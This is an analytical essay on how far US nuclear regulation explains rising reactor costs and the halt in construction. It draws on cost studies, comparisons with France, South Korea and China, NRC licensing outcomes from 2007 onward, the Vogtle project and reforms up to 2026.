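Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to divide responsibility for cost overruns among everyone involved in a project. They started with two model plants from the same database, both opening in 1987. One represented the better projects of the time, with an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and a lead time of 72 months, and the other represented typical projects, with an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and a lead time of 98 months. Including interest at 4 per cent, the typical plant cost $1.31 billion more.

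| Responsible party | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The regulator's share comes almost entirely from an assumption about rework. The model attributes rework to careless engineers, careless builders or incomplete designs, and Forsyth and colleagues blamed the regulator for all rework due to incomplete designs because the NRC often changed its requirements in that period. They admitted that the designers would have been responsible for some of it.

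They also had to assume how competent the other parties were. They scored the engineering firm 1 out of 2 and the builders 1.5, and attributed the remaining rework to incomplete designs. On these assumptions, the regulator caused 36 per cent of the extra cost of rework. Under the same formulas, that share rises to about 80 per cent if the engineering firm scores 2 and falls to zero if it scores 0.

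A small part of the cost increase attributed to the regulator is supported by better evidence, from the 1980 survey in which workers at nuclear sites reported losing a lot of time to missing materials and tools. They each lost only about 2.6 hours a week to inspection delays, or 11 per cent of the unproductive time that did not involve rework. But the survey would not have measured how rules affected plant design.

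Forsyth and colleagues describe the exercise as stylised and meant it mainly as a guide to writing contracts. It is also a poor measure of regulation's share of the historical increase, because both model plants opened in the same year under the same regulator, and the cheaper plant's cost already includes meeting NRC standards. The comparison suggests that, under the same standards, a typical project cost 74 per cent more than a good one.

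### Is there a defensible figure for regulation's share?

The evidence supports attributing roughly 30 to 80 per cent of the rise in costs to regulation. The lower figure comes from the containment building, where the researchers' method probably understates regulation's role, and the upper figure comes from Davis-Besse, where Bassett's method probably overstates it. Both figures come from narrow cases, so neither is a firm limit.

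Better data would narrow the range but would not produce a single correct figure, because regulation and poor management each increase the other's effect on cost. Suppose a well-run plant would cost $1,000 under the old rules. New rules alone would raise the cost to $1,400, and poor management alone would raise it to $1,300. Together they would raise it to $2,000, because a disorganised builder copes badly with changes. The new rules therefore add $400 to the cost of a well-run plant and $700 to the cost of a badly run one, so regulation's share of the $1,000 increase is 40 per cent or 70 per cent, depending on which plant is used to measure it.

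Regulation's share of the cost increase still matters for explaining the halt. By Komanoff's estimates, reactors completed in the 1980s cost 2 to 2.5 times as much to build as coal plants, but could compete only at up to 1.4 times the cost. Reactors begun in 1974–75 had an average overnight cost of $2,346 per kilowatt. They would have needed to cost about $1,310 to $1,640 to compete, assuming coal plant costs were unchanged. Regulation would therefore need to account for about 40 to 60 per cent of the rise since 1966–67 for its removal to make reactors competitive again.

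That threshold falls in the middle of the range, so the American cost data are not enough to determine whether reactors would have remained competitive without the new rules. The calculation also favors the regulation explanation, because it removes every safety requirement added since 1966, including those that followed the Browns Ferry fire. A more restrained regulator would have kept some of those requirements, so the savings would have been smaller.

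## Did countries with other regulators avoid the same rise?

Several countries avoided a rise in reactor costs as steep as America's. But they also differed from the United States in who bought, built and paid for the reactors, so the comparison can't show how much the regulator mattered. It is still useful because the American data could not separate the effect of regulation from that of other changes in the same years. Other countries built similar reactors, often from American designs, under their own regulators.

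If reactor costs stayed low and orders continued abroad, US regulation looks like the cause of the halt. If reactors became too expensive everywhere, the cause is more likely to be the technology itself or a fall in demand. This comparison is imperfect because every country that built reactors also regulated them, and some may have borrowed American rules.

### What did other countries pay?

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the largest comparison. It covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58 per cent of all reactors built. Earlier studies had looked mostly at the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power.

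"Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors" reports that costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more mildly in France, Canada and West Germany, and fell in South Korea. It concludes that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend" in nuclear technology.

Nordhaus repeats the main American result in the Breakthrough Institute's 2024 essay *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. Reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and were later finished had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build.

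These ratios probably exaggerate the effect of the accident. If a utility began two reactors in the same year and one had problems during construction, the other was more likely to open before March 1979. The reactors still unfinished at the time of the accident therefore already included a larger share of troubled projects, before any new rules took effect. The new rules also did not make every plant in that group slow and expensive to build. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the 2016 study, notes that St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

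Roger Pielke Jr. compared several countries in the 2026 AEI paper that attributes the rise to rule changes during construction. He took his figures from Lovering and colleagues, except those for China, which came from a later study.

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly $11,000 (finished after the accident) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun up to the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
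| South Korea | $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997), then $1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–13) |
| China | $5,180 (begun 1987) | About $1,300 (most recent) |

(Overnight costs per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The Japanese row leaves out the first imported reactors, which were small or experimental and cost much more.)

Japan is harder to classify than either side suggests. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus listed Japan among the countries with stable or declining costs. But Japanese reactors begun after 1980 generally cost more than those begun in the 1970s, even though Japanese reactors took only about four years to build on average. Costs rose, then stayed within a higher and wider range. IFP sees a similar pattern in most countries, with costs rising into the 1980s and then levelling off.

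### Do the critics' objections hold up?

Two replies in the same journal objected that overnight cost leaves out interest, which utilities have to pay. One was *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016). The other, *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* (Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues), added that, by the original study's own figures, interest averaged 46 per cent of the upfront cost of an American reactor.

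They are right that overnight cost is a poor guide to whether a reactor is worth buying. But leaving out interest probably makes the United States look better than it should when judging its regulator. The average reactor took 108 months to build in one large American sample and 76 months in France. If a builder spends evenly and borrows at 5 per cent, interest adds about 26 per cent to the American reactor's overnight cost and 18 per cent to the French one's.

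Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that interest rates and financing arrangements differ so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in construction costs. That is a good reason to use overnight cost for this particular test.

The objections to the data are more serious. The French figures came from the Cour des comptes, the national audit office. Koomey and colleagues say the office left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs, so the true overnight total was €83 billion, not €73 billion. The omission makes French reactors look cheaper than they were, but it would hide a rise in costs only if most of the missing money was spent on the later reactors.

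South Korea matters more, because Koomey and colleagues found that it was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era. Its cost figures came from the national nuclear utility, and nobody had independently audited them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the study gave the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 or 28 in different places. South Korea had 24 in 2014, so some of the newest cost figures were probably estimates for unfinished plants.

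That mistake would not affect the fall between 1972 and 1997, but the size of that fall depends heavily on its starting point, Kori 1. The 1972 reactor was South Korea's first commercial unit and an expensive import. Nordhaus himself wrote in 2024 that the country's nine imported reactors, of three different designs, cost about as much as many of the standardised ones built later. The Korean record is therefore better evidence that costs can stay level than that they can halve.

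Gilbert and colleagues also presented their own data on 180 reactors in seven countries. More than 97 per cent cost more than planned, and the median overrun was 65 per cent. The average overrun was 117 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for coal, gas and similar plants and 1 per cent for solar farms.

Lovering and colleagues replied that this confuses cost overruns with cost trends. An overrun is the gap between one reactor's estimated and final cost, and a trend is the change in final cost from one reactor to the next. A country whose builders always estimate half the final cost can have large overruns and no upward trend.

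This is a fair defence of the 2016 study, but the overruns are still a problem for the regulation explanation, in which American overruns came largely from the NRC changing its rules. Only 47 of the 180 reactors were outside the United States and France, and at least 42 of those went over budget, since at most five reactors in the whole sample did not. Builders in Canada, Japan, India, Switzerland and Britain evidently had overruns even though the NRC did not regulate them.

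The finding that costs rose much more in the United States than elsewhere still looks solid after these objections. The claim that nuclear power has no tendency to become more expensive is weaker, because it relies on South Korea.

### What did France do differently?

France is the most useful comparison because it built 58 reactors of one general type, the pressurised water reactor, and most of them followed American designs under licence from Westinghouse. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, describes how the country organised the work. (He later co-wrote one of the two replies to Lovering and colleagues.)

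| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | One state-owned utility | Dozens of utilities, mostly private |
| Designs | Six versions of one reactor type, in three sizes | Two main reactor types, usually customised for each plant |
| Orders | In bulk, as national policy | Plant by plant |
| Regulator | Inside the government until 2006 | A separate federal agency from 1975 |
| Average construction time | 76 months | 108 months |

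After the oil crisis of 1973, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would order about 13,000 megawatts of reactors within two years. Électricité de France (EDF) bought the reactors and managed construction itself. It had thousands of engineers and a strict rule against changing a design midway. Its head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled telling engineers who had an improvement that "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing."

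France's regulators were part of the industry ministry or controlled by the state's nuclear research agency. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which they acted independently of the government bodies promoting the programme. In 2008 the new independent regulator stopped work at a reactor site for a few weeks to enforce quality standards, which he calls a significant change from past practice.

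French costs rose anyway, though researchers disagree about how much. Grubler had no figures for individual reactors, so he divided EDF's total spending each year among the reactors under construction. He estimated that the last four reactors cost about 3.4 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after adjusting for inflation.

The audit office later published the cost of each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* and found that costs had risen by a factor of only about 1.5, from €836 per kilowatt for the first pair to €1,251 for the last. This result depends on the choice of endpoint, because the other pair of the final design cost €1,635. The average cost for the last design was about 65 per cent higher than for the first.

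Grubler found a smaller rise in costs for the years closest to the American boom, about two-thirds between 1974 and 1984. If American overnight costs had risen by the same proportion from their 1966–67 level of $623 per kilowatt, reactors begun in 1974–75 would have cost about $1,040 per kilowatt instead of $2,346. That is well below the $1,310 to $1,640 at which they could have competed with coal.

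This calculation makes France look better than it should, because France started later. Its first reactors copied an American plant, Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, so French builders began with a design whose early problems American utilities had already paid to discover. Even so, the calculation suggests that something specific to the United States made its reactors uncompetitive.

### Was that something the regulator?

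We can't isolate the regulator's effect on costs by comparing France with the US, because the two countries differed in other ways too. EDF, the French utility, bought dozens of similar reactors, so it could spread the cost of engineering and keep experienced crews together. It also managed its own construction, which gave it more reason to control costs than a contractor on cost-plus terms. EDF would have had these advantages under a strict regulator too.

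The French approach may also have depended on a weak regulator. Boiteux could forbid design changes only because nobody outside the programme was ordering them. If the NRC had supervised EDF, it might have required changes halfway through each series, which would have reduced the savings from repetition.

Researchers disagree about why costs rose in France. Grubler blames the move to larger reactors, the replacement of Westinghouse's tested design with a French one, and a slower pace of construction once the country had too many plants. He thinks safety improvements played only a small part. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that French reactors with better safety records cost more, and concluded that safety improvements probably contributed to the rise.

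They also found that costs fell by about 0.6 per cent for each earlier reactor of the same type. This is the best direct evidence that standard designs saved money in France, but it is fragile. Their data covered only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time all increased together. They found no significant effect with an ordinary regression, and got this result only with a technique that combines related variables.

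In *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Nordhaus argues that standard designs get too much credit for holding down costs. Most American reactors were also variations on two basic designs, from Westinghouse and General Electric, and costs rose in France and Britain despite standardisation. He thinks state ownership did more to hold costs down abroad. In the United States, he points to two jumps in cost, each after a major change in the rules. Reactors finished under the rules that followed the 1971 Calvert Cliffs decision took over two years longer and cost about 25 per cent more than earlier ones. The second, much larger jump followed Three Mile Island.

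The timing fits his argument, but a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in those years. His position has also shifted. In 2016 he emphasised that costs had been stable or falling in many countries, which made the United States look exceptional. In 2024 he wrote that costs had risen "so consistently in so many different places" that neither private ownership nor a lack of standard designs could explain it. If costs rose consistently under many regulators, the NRC's behaviour can't fully explain the rise either.

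Nordhaus can answer that safety regulation raises costs everywhere because engineers design reactors to satisfy it. His example is the EPR, a large European reactor with two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems. He estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor.

The EPR also allows a better test, because builders in three countries used the same design under different regulators. In Finland, its expected cost had risen from €3 billion to €5.7 billion by 2010. In France, it had risen from €3.3 billion to €6 billion by 2011. At Taishan in China, the final cost was about 70 per cent above the original budget. The similar overruns suggest that the design, or the difficulty of building something so complicated for the first time, mattered more than the national regulator. But if Nordhaus is right that safety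 rules made the design so complicated, regulation is still partly responsible, and comparing these countries would not show it, because the same safety features added to the cost in all three.

### Did French orders continue?

French orders continued for about a decade after American ones collapsed, then nearly stopped too. In 1973 French planners expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000, but it used about 300 and 430. The government cut back its ordering programme in 1982 and 1983, and after 1986 EDF ordered only two more reactors of the generation it finished building around 2000.

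France made this decision because it had built too many power stations, not because a regulator forced it to. It ended up exporting about a fifth of its nuclear electricity. This supports the cost-and-demand explanation, since American utilities had also overestimated demand.

The ten-year difference seems to come from the buyers' ability to borrow. American utilities had to persuade private investors to keep lending, and stopped ordering when they couldn't. State-owned EDF kept ordering five or six reactors a year through the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s its debt was nearly twice its annual revenue. A more lenient regulator would not have given an American utility that kind of credit. Public ownership did not guarantee continued building, since the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority also cancelled reactors, but TVA was paying American construction costs.

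### Why did costs fall in China?

China has expanded its nuclear fleet more than any other country in the past two decades. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that China's nuclear construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. By their figures, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s.

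They credit stable regulation, state support and good management, but above all the replacement of imported parts with Chinese ones. Some Chinese-made components, including tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a higher share of domestic content had clearly lower overnight costs.

China's first large reactors were expensive imports, which makes the later decline in its costs look more impressive. The same is true of South Korea. China's biggest saving came from switching to domestic suppliers, which American utilities could not have done because they were already buying from American manufacturers.

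The Chinese study offers little direct evidence about regulation. It measured domestic content for each plant but had no similar measure of how stable or strict the rules were. It also lacked audited costs. In a seminar talk, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, lead researcher Liu explained that he took total investment figures from news reports, yearbooks and environmental assessments, then removed interest by assuming a rate of 3.5 per cent.

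Liu found little sign that experience alone made Chinese reactors cheaper or quicker to build. Construction firms put up buildings faster as they gained experience, but installation firms got slower at fitting equipment, which was becoming more complicated. He also reported that one Chinese design costs about $2,000 per kilowatt in China and roughly twice that in Pakistan, the only country to which China has exported reactors. The low price seems to depend on Chinese suppliers and institutions.

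China tightened its safety standards after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, moving to newer designs with more safety features. The first of these cost more and took longer to build, but orders recovered once they were finished. Finance probably helped, because state-owned developers borrow at 3 to 4 per cent. According to Nye's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, they also receive tax rebates and long-term contracts for their electricity. Cheap loans can't explain a low overnight cost, which excludes interest, but they help explain why construction continued when costs rose.

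Pielke compares these countries and concludes that rising costs in the United States "were the result of policy choices". He gives five reasons for the differences between countries: rule changes during construction, the variety of designs, domestic supply chains, increasingly complicated reactors, and how much control one organisation had over the programme. He recommends that the NRC should have to find a substantial hazard before it can order changes to a half-built plant.

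The international record supports his view that the American rise was not inevitable, but it gives less support to ranking regulation first among the causes. Only one of his five reasons is mainly about the regulator, and his case for it rests heavily on the 2.8-fold increase after Three Mile Island, which partly reflects comparing troubled projects with smoother ones. A government could have made different "policy choices" about utility ownership without changing any safety rules.

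### Did reactor building stop elsewhere?

A national regulator can halt a technology only in its own country, and reactor building continued abroad throughout the American halt. France connected most of its reactors to the grid in the 1980s, and many of them were Westinghouse designs that American utilities had stopped buying. Japan and South Korea also kept building.

Liu notes that most countries stopped building reactors after the 1990s. The NRC had no authority outside the US, so other countries' decisions must have had other causes, such as weak demand, high costs, public opposition or their own regulators.

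Reactor construction then moved to the countries that still wanted reactors. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*, construction began on ten reactors in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. (The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* counts two in Russia.) Over the past decade, 94 per cent of reactors started were of Chinese or Russian design. The 2026 starts are more varied, and by the end of September the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* had listed eleven, in China, Russia, Hungary, India, South Korea and Canada.

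The United States had some influence over foreign reactors through its technology. The Westinghouse licence at first required French companies to get the US government's approval before exporting reactors. But that requirement gave France a reason to develop its own design, and easier exports were one of the official justifications.

A country that bans a technology may still be able to use its output. Italy has no working nuclear plants, but it imports nuclear electricity from France.

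## What happened when the regulator granted licences again?

Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new power reactors, and utilities have finished two of them. If the lack of a licence had been the main obstacle, utilities should have built most of the 14. This is the most direct test of that idea in the American record, but it is a weaker test of the claim that safety rules made reactors too expensive, because a licence permits construction without lowering its cost.

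### How does a combined licence work?

Under the old procedure, a utility paid for most of a plant before learning whether it would be allowed to run the plant. The NRC's 1989 rules moved the main decision to before construction. The NRC's *New Reactor Licensing Process Lessons Learned Review* (2013) describes three approvals. A design certification approves a standard reactor design for use at any suitable site. An early site permit approves a site before the utility has chosen a design. A combined licence covers building and operating a particular plant. A utility that picks a certified design and an approved site has few safety and environmental questions left to settle.

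The plant still has to pass a check before it runs. The licence lists the inspections and tests the owner must carry out and the criteria the results must meet. Once the owner reports that these are complete, the NRC decides whether the criteria have been met. The NRC has already approved the design as safe enough, so at this stage it checks only that the builder followed it. The drawback is that a builder who wants to depart from some of the approved details during construction first needs a licence amendment.

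Five certified designs are active, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to leverage previous approvals for large LWRs* (2026), and in 2025 the NRC extended the life of a certification from 15 years to 40. American utilities have finished reactors of only one of these designs, Westinghouse's AP1000. In November 2023, NuScale, whose small reactor is another of the five, lost its first customer, a group of mostly small municipal power systems in and around Utah. The group's members would not commit to buying enough of the plant's electricity after its expected cost rose.

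### What became of the applications of 2007 to 2009?

Conditions looked good for reactors in the mid-2000s because natural gas was getting more expensive and utilities expected limits on carbon dioxide. In 2005 Congress offered tax credits, loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delay. The NRC prepared for a rush of applications. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, report that between 2005 and 2010 the agency's yearly budget rose from $669 million to over $1 billion and its staff grew from 3,100 to over 4,000.

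The NRC received 18 applications, covering 28 reactors, and approved eight of the applications, for the 14 reactors below. Accounts of this period often mention applications for 31 reactors, but the Congressional Research Service (2011) gave 31 as the number of applications that companies had announced. The dates come mainly from the NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* and *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications*.

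| Reactors | Applied | Licensed | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | March 2008 | February 2012 | 3.9 | Opened in 2023 and 2024 |
| Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | March 2008 | March 2012 | 4.0 | Abandoned in 2017 |
| Fermi 3, Michigan | September 2008 | May 2015 | 6.6 | Never started |
| South Texas 3 and 4 | September 2007 | February 2016 | 8.4 | Never started, licences ended |
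| Levy 1 and 2, Florida | July 2008 | October 2016 | 8.2 | Never started, licences ended |
| Lee 1 and 2, South Carolina | December 2007 | December 2016 | 9.0 | Never started |
| North Anna 3, Virginia | November 2007 | June 2017 | 9.5 | Never started |
| Turkey Point 6 and 7, Florida | June 2009 | April 2018 | 8.8 | Never started |

The NRC licensed 14 of the 28 reactors, and companies withdrew or suspended their applications for the other 14. The NRC refused none of the 28. (The only combined licence it has denied was for a small reactor in Idaho, which the company Oklo applied for in 2020.) Utilities started building four of the 14 licensed reactors. Six of the unused licences are still valid, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) notes that no one has announced plans to use them.

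The waits were long, partly because of the NRC. It wanted to get started, so it accepted some applications that were too incomplete for it to set a review schedule. It later acknowledged that this prolonged the reviews. Applicants also kept changing their designs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes many of the slowest steps to procedures the commissioners could change themselves, such as the format of hearings and the scope of the advisory committee's review.

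In 2009 two members of Congress raised concerns about delays, and the NRC's chairman asked the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, to investigate. The center found no evidence that the agency or the industry had needlessly delayed the process. But it reported in April 2010, when no application was yet three years old, so its finding doesn't cover the reviews that eventually took eight or nine years.

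Most of these projects were in trouble well before nine years had passed, although a wait that long could easily ruin a project because the market may change completely in that time. In May 2011, nine months before the NRC issued its first combined licence, the Congressional Research Service identified only a handful moving towards construction. Even if every review had been as quick as Vogtle's, most owners would have lost interest before theirs was finished. Their loss of interest probably caused some of the later delay, because a utility with no plans to build soon has little reason to hurry its regulator.

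### Why did utilities leave licensed reactors unbuilt?

Cheap gas was the main reason. New drilling methods opened up large deposits of shale gas, which brought down the price of electricity. Longstreth and colleagues write that gas plants became quicker to build, cheaper to run and less risky than reactors. The recession that began in 2007 also slowed growth in electricity demand, and Congress did not pass the carbon limits that would have made gas plants more expensive. Even the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade group, says in *Nuclear Power in the USA* that low gas prices since about 2010 dampened plans for new reactors.

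The Fukushima accident of March 2011 added to these problems by reviving public fears and taking up much of the NRC's time. A year later the agency ordered new safety measures. South Texas shows how several causes could combine. NRG Energy, the main investor, gave up on the two reactors soon after Fukushima and wrote off $331 million. Analysts pointed to low electricity prices in Texas, further licensing delays, a lack of other financing, and the finances of the project's Japanese partner, which owned the Fukushima plant. The NRC approved the reactors almost five years later, when little of the project remained.

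Reactors that were already running also struggled to compete with gas. Thirteen American reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, and the Congressional Research Service found that seven of them could not compete in their regional electricity markets. These plants had held operating licences for decades, and their owners had long since paid to build them. Neither slow licensing nor high construction costs can explain those closures, although the cost of following the NRC's operating rules may have contributed. Utilities had no good reason to start new reactors if finished ones couldn't make money.

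Both projects that went ahead belonged to utilities with captive customers. That helped but was not enough, because the utilities behind Levy, Lee and Turkey Point also had captive customers and their projects did not go ahead.

### Why was Vogtle seven years late?

Georgia Power told its state commission in 2008 that Vogtle 3 and 4 would be cheaper and much quicker to build than earlier reactors, according to IEEFA, an energy finance research institute. The reactors would use the AP1000, a standard design with large parts made in factories as modules. The original plan was to spend $14 billion and open the reactors in 2016 and 2017, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. They opened in July 2023 and April 2024. S&P Global (2024) reports that estimates of the total cost had by then reached $32 billion to $35 billion or more.

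The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, blames the regulator for part of the delay. Nichol (2022), in *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned*, lists an 11-month delay in approving the design, an 8-month delay in issuing the licence, and a redesign to meet a rule that new reactors must withstand an aircraft crash. The NRC made that rule after the September 2001 attacks. Nichol also counts 215 licensing actions and 143,000 inspection hours.

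The first reactor opened about 87 months after its planned date of April 2016. The two delays Nichol measured add up to 19 months, or about a fifth of that time. They probably overlapped, because the NRC reviewed the design and the licence application at the same time. Nichol doesn't say how long the aircraft redesign took.

Counting from the day the regulator issued the licence, in February 2012, also excludes its early delays. The owners' plan allowed five years from the first safety-related concrete to opening. Five years from the licence would have been February 2017, and the reactor opened more than six years after that.

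Regulation could have caused some of that later delay too, through amendments and inspections. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024) concludes that regulation caused no unnecessary delay. NRC staff almost always dealt with requests by the date the owners wanted, and they authorised each reactor to operate about a week after the owners reported that every required test was complete. The combined licence clearly worked in this respect, since the finished Vogtle reactors did not sit idle for months, as many finished plants did in the 1980s.

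However, the NRC was judging its own performance, and a delay caused by an overly strict rule would not count as "unnecessary" while the rule was in force. The agency admitted that some of its acceptance criteria were too restrictive or badly worded, and that resolving these problems took extra time. Its inspectors also needed practice. Checking the required tests took about 19,000 hours at the first reactor, compared with an estimate of 15,000, but only about 10,000 at the second.

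Most of the remaining delay seems to have come from construction. American companies had begun almost no reactors for three decades. Longstreth and colleagues describe a shrunken network of suppliers, falling enrolment in nuclear engineering courses and a shortage of skilled workers. Westinghouse, which designed the AP1000 and was the original builder, badly misjudged what Vogtle and Summer would cost to build, even with a certified design and a licence in hand. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2017 after losing about $9 billion, mostly on those two projects.

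Comparing Summer with Vogtle helps to separate the effect of the licence from other factors. Summer had the same reactor design, builder and regulator, and it received its licences seven weeks later. Its owners abandoned it in July 2017, four months after the bankruptcy, while Vogtle's owners carried on. The licence can't account for the difference. Money probably explains much of it, since Vogtle's owners had federal loan guarantees that eventually came to $12 billion and could also charge customers before the plant was finished. Regulators expected Georgia Power to collect $4.1 billion this way, or $913 from each customer, according to Fortune (2023).

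Other utilities have not followed Vogtle's example. No reactor was under construction in the United States when the second unit opened. One state commissioner told S&P Global that his vote for another unit would "require a federal backstop against overruns". He was worried that construction would go over budget, which a licence cannot prevent.

### What have the recent reforms changed?

Congress and the president have both tried to speed up the NRC. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, requires timely and predictable reviews. It also required the agency to rewrite its mission statement and charge developers of advanced reactors less. They now pay $148 per hour of staff time, less than half the normal rate.

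President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It also requires the agency to rewrite all its regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in 18, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. More than 25 sets of rules were in progress by mid-2026, but the agency did not publish some of the most important proposals until July, more than four months after the first deadline.

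The order bases its case against the NRC on how few reactors the agency has authorised since 1978. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. The NRC has since authorised only a fraction of that number, and two of those have opened. According to POWER Magazine, the order also suggests that the NRC designed its hourly fees and long reviews to collect money while "throttling nuclear power development".

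The order's comparison is accurate but misleading. Dozens of reactors with older permits opened in the 1980s, but readers could easily take the comparison to mean that only two have opened since 1978. It also leaves out the number of companies that applied for permission, which was zero for more than twenty years. Of the 14 reactors the NRC licensed from 2012 onwards, 12 were either never started or abandoned by their owners. The long reviews are better evidence for the order's complaint than the small number of reactors.

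Reviews were getting quicker before the order. Kairos Power, which is building low-power test reactors in Tennessee, waited about 26 months for its first construction permit, issued in December 2023. It waited 16 months for its second, issued in November 2024, six months before Trump signed the order. The second application was for similar reactors next to the first reactor, so the NRC had less to learn.

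### Can developers avoid the NRC?

A developer could evidently get from selection to a working test reactor in under a year when the reactor was small and the approver was willing. The Department of Energy has its own authority to approve reactors built under its contracts. A second order of May 2025 told it to use this authority to get at least three test reactors to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. The department chose the first projects in August 2025, and four reactors met the deadline.

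This is the best recent evidence that an alternative to the NRC can speed things up, but it is limited evidence about commercial plants, which have to produce electricity at a competitive price for decades. A reactor that supplies the grid still needs an NRC licence. The order requires the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy has tested, but Longstreth and colleagues point out that even with the department's approval, developers will have to show that their designs meet the NRC's own criteria.

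### Have the permits of 2026 produced reactors?

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026, all under the original two-step procedure.

| Plant | Permit issued | Length of review | Output | Federal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Wyoming | March | 18 months | 345 MW | Up to $1.6 billion |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | September | 14 months | 300 MW | Up to $400 million |
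| Long Mott, Texas | November | 18 months | 320 MW (four reactors) | Up to $1.2 billion |

The NRC finished all three reviews early or on schedule. It had scheduled 27 months for TerraPower, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), and 18 for Clinch River. Utilities that received their permits in 1976 had waited 25 months on average, up from 13 months in 1966, according to Longstreth and colleagues.

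These review times are not directly comparable with the four to nine years that combined licences took, however. All three companies still need an operating licence, which a combined licence would have included. The 14 months at Clinch River also exclude the three and a half years that TVA, the federally owned power company, had already spent obtaining an early site permit. The NRC also counts from the formal start of its review, which was about two months after TVA applied.

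Neither Clinch River nor Long Mott has a firm decision to build. TVA has not announced a construction date for Clinch River. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that TVA says it is still negotiating with its partners over how to share the costs, and that its chief executive says the priority is to keep local customers from bearing the cost of a first-of-a-kind plant.

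The Long Mott nuclear plant would supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical works. The NRC issued the plant's construction permit on 9 November, Patel (2026) reports in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase*. Dow said at the time that it had not made a final decision to go ahead. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and a Dow vice president said it would judge the project on "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability". If the board approves, the plant could start up in the early 2030s.

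These projects can't be counted as failures yet, since Dow's permit is less than a month old. A developer can also use the time to finish its design, which many builders in the 1970s did not do. But the three plants together would produce only about as much electricity as one conventional reactor, and each depends on federal money.

The companies now applying are responding mostly to demand. Data centres have pushed up forecasts of electricity use, and the owners of three closed reactors are working to restart them, two of them to supply data centres. In 2024, before Trump's order, the NRC expected applications for 25 small and advanced reactors by 2029. Faster reviews may help these projects, but customers had returned before the order.

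### Did old rules and lost suppliers still hold reactors back?

Those who blame regulation have a good reply to this. A licence lets a utility build a reactor, but the approved design still has to satisfy decades of accumulated rules, as the aircraft redesign showed. Builders in 2012 also lacked the suppliers and experienced crews that continuous construction would have kept. On this view, regulators had made reactors too expensive long before 2012, and granting a few licences could not reverse that.

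The cost of old rules could well have mattered. The Energy Information Administration estimates that a new nuclear plant opening in 2031 would produce electricity for 8.8 cents a kilowatt-hour after tax credits, compared with 7.7 cents for an efficient gas plant. Nuclear electricity would need to be only about an eighth cheaper to match gas, and simpler rules could plausibly save that much. It would need to be about a third cheaper to match onshore wind, at 5.7 cents, although wind power is not always available. These are estimates for unbuilt plants, and after Vogtle a careful investor would assume that the nuclear figure is too low.

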